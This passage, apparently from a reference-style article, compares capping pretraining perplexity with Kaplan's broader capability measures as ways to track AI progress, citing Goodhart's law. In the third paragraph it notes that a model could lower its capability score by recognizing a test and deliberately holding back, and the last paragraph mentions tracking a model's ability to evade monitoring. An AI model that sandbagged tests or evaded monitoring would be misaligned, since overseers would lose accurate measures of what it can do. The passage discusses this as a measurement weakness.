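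A limit on loss could miss much of the progress in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held for all models, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

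Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a cap, and Goodhart's law is one reason it might not. The data come from a period when developers wanted the lowest loss they could get. Under a cap, they would have a reason to improve everything except the loss, and perhaps to make the loss look worse than it is. Making the loss look worse would be a case of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant of the law, except that developers usually want a score to look better.

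Kaplan's alternative measures have weaknesses too. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's capability score uses item response theory to combine hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The score can therefore miss whatever those benchmarks miss, and outsiders can't easily check it. A model could also lower its score by recognizing a test and holding back. This is probably less of a problem for loss measured right after pretraining.

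The two sides overlap, since both would use more than one measurement. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan would keep loss and also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. With these additions, a developer who disguised a model's loss would also have to disguise what the finished model can do.
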